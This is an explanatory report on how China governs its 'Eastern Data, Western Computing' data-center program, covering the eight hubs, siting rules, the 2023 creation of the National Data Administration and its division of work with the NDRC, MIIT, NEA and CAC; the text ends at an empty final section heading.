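# Governance of China's Eastern Data, Western Computing Program and the National Data Administration

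## What is Eastern Data, Western Computing, and who set it up?

Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算, EDWC) is a Chinese national program that steers data-center construction toward eight approved regions and sends suitable computing work from the populous east of the country to the energy-rich west. It became national policy in a May 2021 plan and started in full in February 2022. Officials call each of the eight regions a national computing hub node (国家枢纽节点), or hub. Within the hubs, they have marked out ten zones, called clusters, where they want large data centers built. Fast links between the hubs should eventually form one national computing network, so that a computing job from Shanghai could run in Ningxia.

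Four central bodies set up the program together. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and the National Energy Administration (NEA) plans the power sector. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecom networks, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. A new agency, the National Data Administration, joined them in 2023 and took on much of the coordination.

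At the program's launch, NDRC official Sun Wei compared it to older schemes that move water from south to north and electricity from west to east, according to China Daily. The comparison is only partly apt. The older schemes supplied regions that were already developed, while EDWC is also meant to bring investment to the interior, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities* pointed out in 2022. The difference that matters more for governance is that a canal determines where water goes, while companies have a say in where they keep their data and tend to prefer having it near their customers.

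### Too little power in the east, too few customers in the west

At the end of 2021, China had 4.15 million data-center racks (the cabinets that hold servers), nearly 80 percent of them in the eastern provinces, according to industry figures in Sixth Tone's *Five Things to Know About China's Mega East-West Data Center Plan* (2022). *China embarks on big data's journey to the west* (Wang, 2022) gives a higher total for the same year, 5.2 million, but the same split. The racks were concentrated in the east because the users were there, but the supply of land and electricity had not kept up with demand.

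Caixin's *China to Build Data Center Clusters Nationwide to Plug Shortage* (2021) summarizes the problem the NDRC described in May 2021. In parts of the east, demand was huge, but tight energy supplies and high electricity prices held back new data centers. The west had plenty of energy and a suitable climate, but narrow network bandwidth and high transmission charges kept eastern customers away.

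On paper, there was a strong financial case for moving data centers west. Electricity makes up more than half of a data center's total costs, a China Mobile manager told reporters cited by Wang, and western power is much cheaper. Cold weather also lets one operator near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, cool its servers with outside air for about five months of the year. Land in Ningxia cost about a twelfth of the Beijing price in 2021, according to figures in the Council on Foreign Relations article.

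Yet data centers in the west were already underused, with average utilization between 30 and 40 percent in 2021, against about two thirds in the east, Sixth Tone reported. A brokerage cited in the article partly blamed "blind expansion" by companies and local governments. Caixin noted that local governments had been asking cloud and telecom companies to build in their territory to support the local economy, and that many required bidders for "smart city" contracts to have a local data center, even where one elsewhere would have been cheaper and more secure.

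From the start, the program had to push computing westward and stop every locality from building its own. These aims conflict somewhat, because a western province that gains national status as a computing base has a new reason to build.

Some observers doubted that the push would work. The Council on Foreign Relations article argued that investing heavily in remote data centers "defies market logic", since the upfront costs are high, the payoff is slow and technology firms prefer to process data near the coast. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Wang's magazine that the west could not rely on subsidized land and electricity forever and needed a wider digital industry around the data centers.

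### The four founding bodies

Each of the four founders has a hand on something that a data center needs.

The NDRC, China's economic planning ministry, drafts the national development plans and has a large say in which regions and major projects get central backing. A program about where to build data centers therefore fits naturally with its other work.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security. It is both a state agency and a Party organ, since it also serves as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. *Cyberspace Governance in China* (Lee, 2022) explains that the CAC has no fixed list of responsibilities and has steadily taken on more. China's Data Security Law makes it the overall coordinator of network data security, which covers data sent from Shanghai to a server in Gansu.

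MIIT oversees telecom networks and the computing industry. Lee writes that it had lost several functions to the CAC by 2022 but kept its influence over how telecom networks get built. Eastern customers depend on those networks to use western data centers.

The NEA, the energy agency, plans and supervises the power sector, including the wind and solar farms that make the western sites attractive. The NDRC, another of the four founders, manages the NEA.

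### From guideline to launch, 2020 to 2022

*Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the idea of inland data centers to Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with a cool climate and abundant hydropower. Li Zhanshu, then a leader of the province and later Xi's chief of staff, proposed a development zone called Gui'an in 2011, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it in early 2014. Tax breaks and well-connected provincial leaders helped draw Tencent, Huawei, Apple and the state telecom companies. Inner Mongolia announced a similar strategy in 2016. MIIT had already published national guidance on where to put data centers in 2013. When the central bodies later chose their hubs, they were largely approving places that local governments had already promoted.

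According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the phrase "Eastern Data, Western Computing" appeared in an NDRC text in March 2020, and Gansu launched a pilot in Lanzhou that September. The idea then became a program in three steps.

The first was a set of Guiding Opinions, which the NDRC and three other central departments released on December 28, 2020. Their goals for 2025 were a structural balance between data centers in the east and the west and better energy efficiency at the large ones (Ouyang, 2020, *Norms to spur big data collaborations*). They also introduced the idea of national hubs. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to promote integrated dev't of big data industry* (2020) names four populous regions but describes the rest only as areas with "abundant energy and suitable climate", which leaves open which western provinces would qualify.

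In the second step, the four bodies issued the hub Implementation Plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, dated May 24, 2021, and published it two days later. It names all eight hub regions and calls for faster work on the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project. Although all four bodies issued the plan, the NDRC drafted it. The document number carries the prefix of the NDRC's high-technology department, according to the summary by 劉 (2021) in *全国一体化のビッグデータセンター協同・革新体系におけるコンピューティングハブの実施プラン*.

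The last step was approving the hubs, which happened in two batches. The hubs in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia were approved in late 2021, according to Sixth Tone. The NDRC announced approval of the hubs in the four populous regions in February 2022, in four separate statements (Fan, 2022, *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth*). On February 17, the government declared the whole program under way, with eight hubs and ten clusters. An official summary in CGTN's *China plans to build 8 national computing hubs with 10 data center clusters* (2022) says this completed the "overall layout".

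| Hub | Role in the 2021 plan | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Demand center | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demand center | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Demand center | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Demand center | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Base for work that can wait | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Base for work that can wait | Horinger |
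| Gansu | Base for work that can wait | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Base for work that can wait | Zhongwei |

Half of the program's eight hubs are places with heavy demand for computing, and much of the program concerns where data centers should go within and around those places. One of them, Chengdu-Chongqing, is in the west, so the hubs don't divide between east and west as neatly as the program's name suggests. *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* (Jin, 2022) counts it among five western hubs, but the plan groups it with Beijing and Shanghai because it has so many users of its own.

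### Which work goes where

The Implementation Plan sorts computing work by how much one-way network delay it can tolerate. This delay is the time data takes to travel from one end of a connection to the other.

The plan gives the western clusters in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia priority for background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup, which can all tolerate some delay. It describes these hubs as a national base for such work. A bank's archive is a good example, because it doesn't matter if retrieving a file takes slightly longer.

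Clusters that serve real-time needs should keep one-way delay within about 20 milliseconds. The plan's examples of such needs include telemedicine, video calls, financial services, the industrial internet and AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests). In the demand-center hubs, planners were to arrange data centers across the main cities and surrounding areas. Zhangjiakou, the cluster for the Beijing region, is in neighboring Hebei.

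Inside cities, the latency limit drops to about 10 milliseconds. The plan reserves these locations for smaller data centers serving users who need delays that short, such as high-frequency traders, connected vehicles and automated factories. It also directs cities to upgrade their existing data centers.

The plan calls for regions outside the eight hubs to build moderately sized data centers for local needs and connect them to the nearest hub. It also allows more hubs to be added later.

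Sixth Tone reported that industry experts thought the 20-millisecond limit very hard to meet, and that some saw no technology that could do it. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal could cover about 4,000 kilometers in a straight line within the limit. But real traffic takes detours and passes through a lot of equipment, which is why the plan also asks for direct high-speed links between clusters and major cities. Those links depend on the telecom operators, which MIIT oversees, and no province can supply them alone.

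The plan also limits how many clusters each hub can start with: two for a hub that spans several jurisdictions, and one for a hub within a single province or autonomous region. These limits allowed up to twelve clusters, but the four bodies approved ten because the Beijing and Greater Bay Area hubs have only one each.

Nearly all of these rules are qualified by the words "in principle" (原则上), including the two delay limits, the caps on clusters, and the general rule that large data centers belong where renewable energy and other resources are plentiful. In Chinese policy documents the phrase means that exceptions are allowed, and it gave provinces and companies considerable leeway. Companies could still build outside the hubs, though Sixth Tone reported that they would forgo local government incentives. In July 2024 the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data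 centers, used stricter language and called for treating the EDWC layout as a "rigid constraint" (刚性约束), but it still said only that new large data centers should preferably be built in the clusters.

### How a region became a hub

The eight regions were on the list from May 2021, but a place on the list did not by itself settle where a cluster would stand or how big it would be. The last part of the Implementation Plan lays out a procedure for that, and the approvals of 2021 and 2022 completed it:

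1. The local authorities set up a coordinating mechanism and name the department responsible.
2. They draft a construction plan for the hub. It has to specify the location, size, network links and energy use of the clusters, set entry standards for new data centers, and propose policy reforms and major projects.
3. They submit the draft to the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the NEA.
4. The four bodies organize specialist institutions and experts to assess the draft and give guidance on it.
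5. The four bodies jointly approve the hub.

The plan's text mentions only assessment and guidance, not the fifth step. In practice, the joint approval mattered most because it confirmed a region's status and its clusters. Hubs also got priority for policy pilots and new internet exchange points, and the four bodies promised projects inside the clusters some help with energy quotas, the caps on how much energy a locality may use.

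Under this arrangement, the central government chose the regions, wrote the siting rules and judged the drafts, while the provinces picked the sites, prepared the land, wrote the entry standards and found the investors. After the approvals, each hub set up a leading group for construction, and provincial leaders headed the groups in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the Yangtze Delta, as Hanso notes. The job was simpler in Guizhou, which answers to one provincial government, than in the Yangtze Delta, where Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui had to fit into one scheme.

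The central government had fewer ways to influence a hub after approving it. The Implementation Plan provides for an evaluation of each hub's overall development, but it sets no deadline for the drafts and no penalty for a hub that falls short. It also doesn't specify which of the four bodies should prevail if they disagree about a draft. A province therefore had to satisfy all four to join the program, but afterward its own leaders and investors largely determined how quickly its hub developed.

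The western hubs moved quickly, and by June 2022 they were writing entry standards for their clusters and upgrading older data centers (杨 and 何, 2022, *释放发展潜能 "东数西算"算力向西火热挺进*). In Qingyang, the Gansu cluster, work had begun in the first half of the year on seven projects worth nearly 2 billion yuan, and an industrial park of about 11 square kilometers was taking shape. China Mobile had finished the foundation piling for one data center there, and China Telecom had just broken ground on another. The city's development plan, published in March, called for 150,000 new standard racks by the end of 2023, equal to almost 3 percent of all racks in use in China in 2021.

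## What did the National Data Administration take over?

By early 2023 the hubs were under construction, but the program still had four central sponsors and no stated leader. That March, a reorganization of the central government created a fifth body, the National Data Administration (国家数据局, NDA). The NDA took over planning digital infrastructure from the NDRC, along with much of the daily work on EDWC. But the NDRC manages the NDA, and the main policy documents still carry several agencies' names.

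### A junior agency with a well-connected head

Premier Li Keqiang signed the reorganization proposal on March 5, 2023, for submission to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) includes the passage on the new agency, which was to coordinate the basic rules for data, the sharing and use of data resources, and planning for "Digital China", the leadership's label for digitizing the economy and society. Xu (2023), in *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, dates the formal release of the full plan to March 16. Liu Liehong became the agency's first head in July, and the agency was inaugurated on October 25, according to Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023). Many English-language sources call it the National Data Bureau.

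The NDA has vice-ministerial rank, according to Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China*. The CAC and MIIT outrank it, while the NEA has the same rank and, like the NDA, is managed by the NDRC. A Chinese government body generally cannot give binding orders to another of equal or higher rank, so the NDA can ask MIIT to get a fiber link built between two hubs but can't order it to.

The agency began with five departments, for general affairs, policy and planning, data resources, the digital economy, and digital technology and infrastructure construction. EDWC fits most naturally under the last of these. By March 2026 the NDA had added a sixth department, for international cooperation on data governance, and had one affiliated research institute, according to GMT8 Press' *The National Bureau of Statistics has established a new International Data Governance* (2026). The article's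 translation mislabels the NDA as the statistics bureau.

Liu still runs the agency. Yicai's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏赴黑龙江省调研数字中国建设工作* (2026) reported that he toured Harbin, in the northeast, as the agency's director and Party secretary on November 25 and 26, 2026. One stop was a large China Mobile center for intelligent computing, the Chinese policy term for computing capacity built for AI. Harbin's province, Heilongjiang, is not one of the eight hub regions.

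Liu's career may offset some of the agency's low rank. He came to the NDA from China Unicom, one of the three big state telecom operators, and had earlier held senior posts at MIIT and the CAC. He therefore knew the industry that builds the networks and the two ministries that the NDA most needed to work with. He also belongs to the NDRC's Party group (second GMT8 Press item, 2026), the commission's inner leadership, which makes him one of the people who supervise his agency.

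### The duties that moved

The reorganization plan lists nine duties, five from the CAC and four from the NDRC:

| From the CAC | From the NDRC |
|---|---|
| Drafting the program for Digital China | Planning the development of the digital economy |
| Promoting digital technology in public services and social governance | Carrying out the national big data strategy |
| Coordinating smart city construction | Building the basic rules for data as a factor of production |
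| Coordinating the use and sharing of important national information resources | Advancing the layout and construction of digital infrastructure |
| Linking information resources across industries and departments | |

The last NDRC duty, "advancing the layout and construction of digital infrastructure" (推进数字基础设施布局建设), bears most directly on EDWC. Chinese planners use "layout" to mean deciding what goes where, and the program is largely a decision about where to put data centers. This duty moved from the NDRC to an agency that the NDRC manages. The CAC gave up substantial responsibilities in the reform, but none involved data-center siting, and no duties were transferred from MIIT or the NEA.

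The NDA now also coordinates smart city policy, which has some bearing on the program because local governments had used smart city contracts to get data centers built in their territory. The NDA could discourage this practice, although the plan doesn't link smart city policy to data center construction.

The CAC kept its security powers. In the official explanation of the plan, State Councilor Xiao Jie wrote that arrangements for data security, the supervision of industry data and digital government would stay broadly stable. According to The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau*, the CAC continued to lead cybersecurity reviews and the rules on sending data abroad, while industry regulators went on classifying data in their own sectors. Inside Privacy (2023), a legal blog, expected personal information protection to stay outside the NDA's remit as well. An operator in Gansu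 that stores data for a Shanghai bank therefore still had to deal with all its old regulators, as well as a new planning agency.

### Why the government wanted a data agency

Xiao explained the change in fairly general terms, saying that data and the digital economy had become a foundation for development and national competitiveness, so the government needed to manage and use data better and should put the relevant duties in one place.

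According to Xu, about 15 government organizations helped regulate data, and their work was poorly coordinated. In July 2022 the State Council approved a joint meeting of 20 central bodies on the digital economy, led by the NDRC. Xu thought the NDA might replace or lead this meeting. Eighteen provinces already had their own data bureaus.

The China Project described the reform as an attempt to separate economic policy on data from security policy. It said the CAC had extended its authority from online content and cybersecurity into areas such as rural digitization, and that an emphasis on security had sometimes hurt business. Moving the development work to the NDRC countered that expansion. The article also criticized wasteful competition among local governments, which had opened dozens of data exchanges (marketplaces for buying and selling data) when fewer, larger ones would have worked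 better. Data centers suffered from the same wasteful competition, so an agency with a national view could plausibly help with both.

It was less certain whether a vice-ministerial agency could get full ministries to cooperate. Xu wrote that the boundary between the NDA and the CAC was not clearly drawn, and Inside Privacy advised companies to watch how the NDA got along with the CAC and MIIT. The China Project expected some resistance to the agency's initiatives but thought the NDRC's influence might help overcome it.

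Three years later, Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, was more pessimistic. Cory argued that the CAC prioritizes security while the NDA prioritizes getting data to circulate, and that no institution below the CAC can settle a conflict between them. In practice, the CAC would then judge disputes in which it is a party. Cory's main example is a January 2026 CAC draft on classifying financial data, which in Cory's reading effectively overrides a system set up by the central bank. The draft is good evidence that the CAC is willing to move into another body's area of responsibility, but weaker evidence about the NDA, because the system was the central bank's. It also doesn't concern data centers, where the two agencies have less to disagree about.

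### The Implementing Opinions of December 2023

Two months after its inauguration, the NDA announced the most important EDWC document since the 2022 launch, issued jointly with the program's four founders. Its title translates roughly as Implementing Opinions on Deepening the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" Project and Accelerating the National Integrated Computing Power Network (发改数据〔2023〕1779号). Global Times' *China aims to establish a comprehensive computing power infrastructure system by 2025* (2023) attributes the news to the NDA's official WeChat account.

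The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* relays an NDA official's remarks to Xinhua about what still needed fixing. The official said the gap between east and west had narrowed, but the hubs had an uneven mix of computing types and the clusters had inadequate security. Poor network quality and a limited ability to dispatch jobs (assign them to available centers, often in another region) were keeping eastern work from moving west.

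The Opinions organize the response under five "coordinations" (五个统筹), which the NDA set out in the *People's Daily* interview *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024):

1. Plan general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing together.
2. Coordinate computing among the eastern, central and western regions.
3. Develop computing along with the data and algorithms that use it.
4. Combine computing with green electricity, for example by letting small renewable producers take part in green power trading.
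5. Pursue growth and security together, with test sites and cyberattack exercises for the hubs.

The second coordination includes a pairing scheme (结对子), in which western hubs would team up with eastern and central cities and arrange to dispatch computing jobs between them. Chinese regional policy has long paired richer provinces with poorer ones for aid. In EDWC, pairing addresses the west's shortage of customers by giving at least one government a reason to send work to each paired western hub. But the NDA official didn't name any pairs or specify any volumes of work, and a city government can't easily tell private companies where to run their software.

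The goals for the end of 2025 were more specific. Li (2024), in *Plan to Accelerate National Computing Power Network Development*, lists three for the hubs:

- They should account for more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power.
- Their newly built data centers should get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources.
- Their computing resources should have a utilization rate "significantly higher" than the national average.

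The 60 percent goal applies only to additions, so it doesn't cover existing data centers in the east. The utilization goal has no numerical target, although unused capacity was the west's best-known problem. Li also reports that the relevant departments would introduce incentives later, so the document set goals before anyone had decided how to reward meeting them.

The Opinions also called for the program's siting plan to act as a "rigid constraint", a phrase that the July 2024 action plan for greener data centers repeated.

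In the interview, the NDA official presented two companion ideas, "eastern data, eastern computing" and "western data, western computing", for work that has to run near its users, such as self-driving and securities trading. The official said both AI training and AI inference could be done in the west, whereas the 2021 Implementation Plan had classified inference as real-time work. The interview didn't amend the plan, but the western hubs could now cite the NDA when bidding for inference work.

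### Who builds the network?

The *People's Daily* asked the NDA who would build the national computing network. An NDA official replied that the NDRC, the NDA and MIIT would work with the CAC and the NEA to strengthen overall coordination of EDWC. They would work through an existing coordination mechanism for new infrastructure (新型基础设施建设推进协调机制), use both government and market forces, and resolve major construction problems. They would also consider enlarging the hubs' initial development zones at a suitable time.

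The official's answer in Chinese used the word 会同 ("together with"). In official Chinese, the bodies named before this word normally lead and those named after it take part. In the 2021 procedure, all four founders received and jointly approved the hubs' drafts. By the NDA's account in 2024, the NDA was one of three leaders, and the CAC and the NEA had a supporting role. The official didn't say who chairs the coordination mechanism or what happens when its members disagree.

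### Did the NDA take over coordination?

The NDA took over the daily work of coordinating EDWC and explaining the program to the public. In the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*, Liu argues for a unified system and warns local governments to "avoid haphazard construction". The NDA also issues some plans in its own name. *国家数据局明确八方面重点任务* (邱, 2026) reports that its priorities for the digital economy in 2026 include speeding up the national computing network and planning data, networks, computing and energy together.

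The claim is much less accurate for decisions that bind other ministries. The July 2024 action plan assigns the work of improving data-center siting to the NDRC, MIIT, the NEA and the NDA "according to their duties" (按职责分工), without naming a leader. The NDRC, the NDA and MIIT later issued joint guidelines on national data infrastructure. CSET's translation, *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, notes that the text doesn't identify which ministries will implement or enforce the plan. MIIT has also kept its own projects. In February 2026 it began setting up a national system of nodes for connecting computing resources, which overlaps with the network the NDA promotes.

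The NDRC remains visibly senior to the National Data Administration. At the National Data Work Meeting in December 2025, NDRC chair Zheng Shanjie gave a speech and Liu presented the work report, according to SESEC's *China Sets 2026 Key Work Agenda at National Data Working Meeting*.

Document numbers suggest that responsibility for EDWC passed from the NDRC's high-technology department to the NDA, while the documents stayed in the NDRC's own series. The Guiding Opinions of December 2020, which China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* attributes to the same four founders, are numbered 发改高技〔2020〕1922号. The first two characters stand for the NDRC and the next two for "high technology". The Implementing Opinions of 2023 and a guideline on the data industry numbered in the 2024 series have 数据, "data", in place of 高技. The transfer is only an inference, since a code could follow a document's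 subject rather than its drafters, but it fits The China Project's account of the reform, in which the new agency absorbed data-related planning from the high-technology department.

The NDA may also get help from a new state company. On October 20, 2026, the government set up the National Data Group, which has 30 billion yuan in registered capital and a mandate that includes connecting data infrastructure. *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团* (Stokols, 2026) describes the NDA as setting policy and the company as carrying it out in the market. The company's general manager, Chen Ronghui, was previously a deputy head of the NDA. Other parts of the state own the company, however: the three telecom operators hold 45 percent between them, the two grid companies 25 percent, the agency that supervises central state firms 20 percent, and a Xiong'an development company 10 percent.

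## How do the central agencies divide the work now?

In 2026 China's top leaders put the national computing network on their agenda. On April 28 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for faster planning and construction of six kinds of infrastructure: water networks, power grids, computing, communications, urban underground pipelines and logistics (Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work*, 2026). Officials call these the "six networks" (六张网).

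Five agencies share the work below that level. The NDRC does the overall planning. The NDA coordinates EDWC from day to day and oversees a national platform that monitors computing centers. MIIT handles telecom links and technical standards, the NEA handles electricity, and the CAC handles security. The NDA and MIIT overlap the most, since both monitor computing capacity and promote platforms for sharing it.

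### What the "six networks" decision changed

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) had already made the program part of national policy. The plan calls for "deepening" EDWC and building a multilevel system of computing facilities and a national integrated computing network, according to *People's Daily*'s *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026). Xinhua's *"十五五"开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) quotes other passages that call for orderly construction under a coordinated layout and stronger nationwide monitoring and dispatch.

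The State Council discussed the computing network on September 11, at an executive meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The official readout, Xinhua's *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2026), describes the network as basic support for AI. It calls for better monitoring and dispatch, more backbone fiber, closer links between computing and power planning, and a bigger role for the market. The meeting seems to have given directions without adopting a new policy document, since the readout uses "studied" (研究) for the computing network but "reviewed and approved" (审议通过) for a draft regulation on charitable foundations.

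This high-level attention should help the NDA. It still can't give orders to MIIT, but it can now cite a Politburo decision and a State Council instruction, so a ministry that delays is now holding up a national priority rather than just a junior agency's request.

The decision also strengthens the NDRC, because computing is now part of a package the NDRC coordinates. In May the commission promised plans and implementation schemes for the six networks. At a press conference on July 31, its spokesperson Jiang Yi described them as one closely connected system, according to National Business Daily's *国常会* (2026). In Jiang's example, the grid supplies clean power, the communications network carries data between regions, and the computing network helps run the grid.

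The leadership had an economic motive as well. In *推进"六张网"建设、发展智能经济新形态* (2026), Sun Xuegong of the NDRC's macroeconomic research academy told CCTV that the six networks and some other public facilities would account for about 7 trillion yuan of investment in 2026. Xinhua cites an estimate, without a time frame, that direct investment in the computing network alone should reach on the order of a trillion yuan. The agencies therefore have a reason to start projects quickly, though the State Council wants construction to stay "regulated and orderly".

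Neither readout names a lead agency for the computing network or explains who settles disputes. The higher rank makes cooperation harder to refuse, but the agencies still have to divide the work among themselves.

### Each agency's task and tools

The table pieces that division together from the agencies' plans and public statements.

| Agency | Main task | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Overall planning and policy guidance | Five-year plans, coordination of the six networks, joint policy documents |
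| NDA | Day-to-day coordination of EDWC | Annual work plan, monitoring and dispatch platform, model projects |
| MIIT | Telecom links and interconnection | Technical standards, regional nodes, its own monitoring |
| NEA | Electricity for data centers | Energy plans, grid planning, green power policy |
| CAC | Data and network security | Security reviews, rules on sending data abroad, some joint plans |

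The **NDRC** describes its role as limited. In June 2026, its spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the commission would work with other departments to "strengthen coordination and provide policy guidance" (China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, 2026). Xinhua reported that Li also promised a moderate expansion of direct lines between hubs and more market-based dispatch. The NDRC can shape both through its plans, but telecom operators have to lay the lines and computing companies have to offer the capacity.

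The **NDA** sets its priorities in an annual work plan for the digital economy. The 2026 plan, released in May, covers the national computing network but particularly emphasizes data for AI, according to China Daily's *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (2026). It also covers data markets, data labeling and other data infrastructure, so computing is only part of the NDA's job. The agency also selects model projects, which lets it promote an approach without ordering anyone to adopt it.

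**MIIT** has the most direct influence over the connections between data centers because it regulates the telecom operators. Its 2023 computing plan set a 2025 target of keeping delay between clusters to no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. It also called for direct links between clusters.

The **NEA** is becoming more important as data centers use more electricity. It could once treat them as a minor category of customer, but now has to plan power supply around them. Data centers consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 1.6 percent of the national total, according to NEA data in Xinhua's *算电协同（上）* (2026). Their consumption is forecast to reach 800 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030, or about 6 percent of the total, according to an NEA press conference reported in China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026).

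The NEA's director, Wang Hongzhi, and the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, both belong to the NDRC's Party group, so the leaders of these three agencies can settle matters inside the commission. The other two agencies, MIIT and the CAC, are outside the group, so disputes with them have to go through formal coordination between ministries or to a higher level.

The **CAC** has the smallest visible role in building the network, but it works on more than security. In September 2026, its Party office and six other departments issued a plan for making digital industries greener. The plan covers steering computing toward regions rich in clean energy and dispatching computing and power together, according to Yicai's *七部门：探索算力设施800V高压直流供电架构，推动超百千瓦单机柜部署* (2026). The energy agencies' plans also cover both subjects. MIIT also works on security, with its own plans for protecting computing networks.

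### Do the NDA and MIIT duplicate each other?

MIIT's independent line of policy began before the NDA opened. Its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) is dated October 8, 2023, seventeen days before the NDA's inauguration. MIIT issued the plan with the CAC's Party office, the education ministry, the health commission, the central bank and the agency that supervises central state firms. The NDRC and the NEA, both founders of EDWC, were not among the issuers.

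The plan's contents suggest that absence has more to do with subject matter than with rivalry. Much of the text concerns uses of computing in particular industries, and several of the co-issuers regulate those industries. The central bank, for instance, regulates finance, which has its own section. This explanation is incomplete, because the plan also has a section on energy and the NEA didn't sign. Still, MIIT accepted the NDRC's map of hubs. Under the plan, the four populous hubs are to build in an orderly way, and the four western hubs are to make better use of what they have.

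The plan also has MIIT watch for unused capacity by monitoring the rack-up rate, which is the share of a data center's rack capacity that holds installed servers. It calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where the rate is below 50 percent but doesn't mention a power to veto them.

MIIT went further with an interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), which aims to connect computing centers that have different owners and use different chips. It works in roughly this order:

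1. Each pool of computing that is open to outside customers gets a standard identifier, which records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications.
2. Regional and industry platforms connect these pools, show their status and match them with customers.
3. A national platform assigns the identifiers, monitors operations and publishes market information.

MIIT's goal for 2026 was to connect the public computing resources of the leading companies. It wants nearly all public computing in the country to have standardized connections by 2028.

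The plan cites both the December 2023 Implementing Opinions on EDWC and MIIT's own 2023 plan as part of its basis, so on paper MIIT is helping to carry out the joint program. But the plan also calls for upgrading other dispatch platforms, including those of local governments and companies, to common standards. Whoever writes those standards will have considerable influence over how the platforms work, regardless of which agency is formally in charge of them.

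MIIT appears to be working mainly through its own chain of command. The plan's closing instructions tell the "units" carrying it out to seek support from local governments, which implies that the units are not local governments themselves. The NDA, by contrast, has counterparts in provincial data bureaus. A province could therefore receive requests about the same data center from both MIIT and the NDA.

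By September 2026 there were 17 approved regional interconnection nodes, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). That is more than twice the number of EDWC hubs, so the nodes and hubs can't correspond one to one. The article also describes a national computing service platform that is connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions and has attracted more than 10,000 business users. It doesn't name the agency in charge, but the platform as described resembles the national one in MIIT's plan.

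The NDA's platform also monitors computing capacity across the country and is meant to help dispatch work to it. Xinhua's July account presents MIIT's automated monitoring and the NDA's plans for monitoring and dispatch together, as steps toward a single national record of computing resources, but doesn't describe any data passing between them. MIIT's interconnection plan doesn't mention the NDA's platform.

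The two agencies' systems therefore overlap in function, although they could complement each other. MIIT's identifiers and common interfaces would make it easier for any national platform, including the NDA's, to find and compare resources. It is unclear whether the NDA's platform uses them in practice. None of these plans or reports describes an open conflict between the two agencies, and the overlap doesn't prove one, because duplication is common among Chinese ministries.

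The immediate problem for companies is the number of separate platforms, which include China Computing Net. One data center in the Tianfu cluster near Chengdu has listed about 10,000 PFLOPS on China Computing Net's western dispatch platform. When a technology firm urgently needed capacity for training, staff used that platform to match it with available machines. MIIT's plan names China Computing Net among the platforms that should move to common standards.

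### Monitoring two thirds of the capacity

By late August 2026 the NDA's platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS (1,450 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That was about 66 percent of the June national total, which Xinhua reported as 2,185 EFLOPS.

That figure is probably a little too high, because the total kept growing between June and August. It had risen by about 100 EFLOPS per month from 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March. At the same pace, the total would have been close to 2,400 EFLOPS by the end of August and the monitored share about 61 percent. A September headline in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), gives the share as "over 60 percent", which is consistent with both calculations.

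In 2021, central planners had to judge the hubs largely by racks and construction plans. With a national platform, they can see more of what exists and have a better basis for questioning a province that wants to build more.

But monitoring a computing center doesn't give the NDA the power to send work there. If the platform shows spare chips in Gansu while a company in Shanghai is short of capacity, the owner in Gansu still has to offer the chips at an acceptable price, and the company has to agree to move its job. The company's software also has to run on that type of chip, its data has to be allowed to leave, and the network link has to be fast enough. Officials monitoring the platform don't directly control any of these conditions.

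The platform's full name is also a reason for caution, since in August it was still a "trial and verification platform" (试验验证平台) for monitoring and dispatch. More than 20 organizations that dispatch computing jobs had just joined it, and they still do most of the matching of jobs to machines. This fits the NDRC's promise of market-based dispatch. The network is developing more like a marketplace with good central statistics than like a power grid, where a control room can order a plant to raise or lower its output.

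Dispatching computing jobs between centers can work where one operator has the necessary control. A supercomputing center in Zhengzhou is a core node of another national network. A manager at the technology company Sugon told Xinhua there that moving jobs between centers had raised utilization across that network from under 50 percent to full capacity. Sugon has an interest in a good result, and the article gives no other figures. Nationwide, standards for connecting different chips and dispatching work between regions have progressed slowly, according to *Economic Daily*'s *数据中心建设强化"算电协同"* (2026).

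### Compute-electricity coordination as a test of joint work

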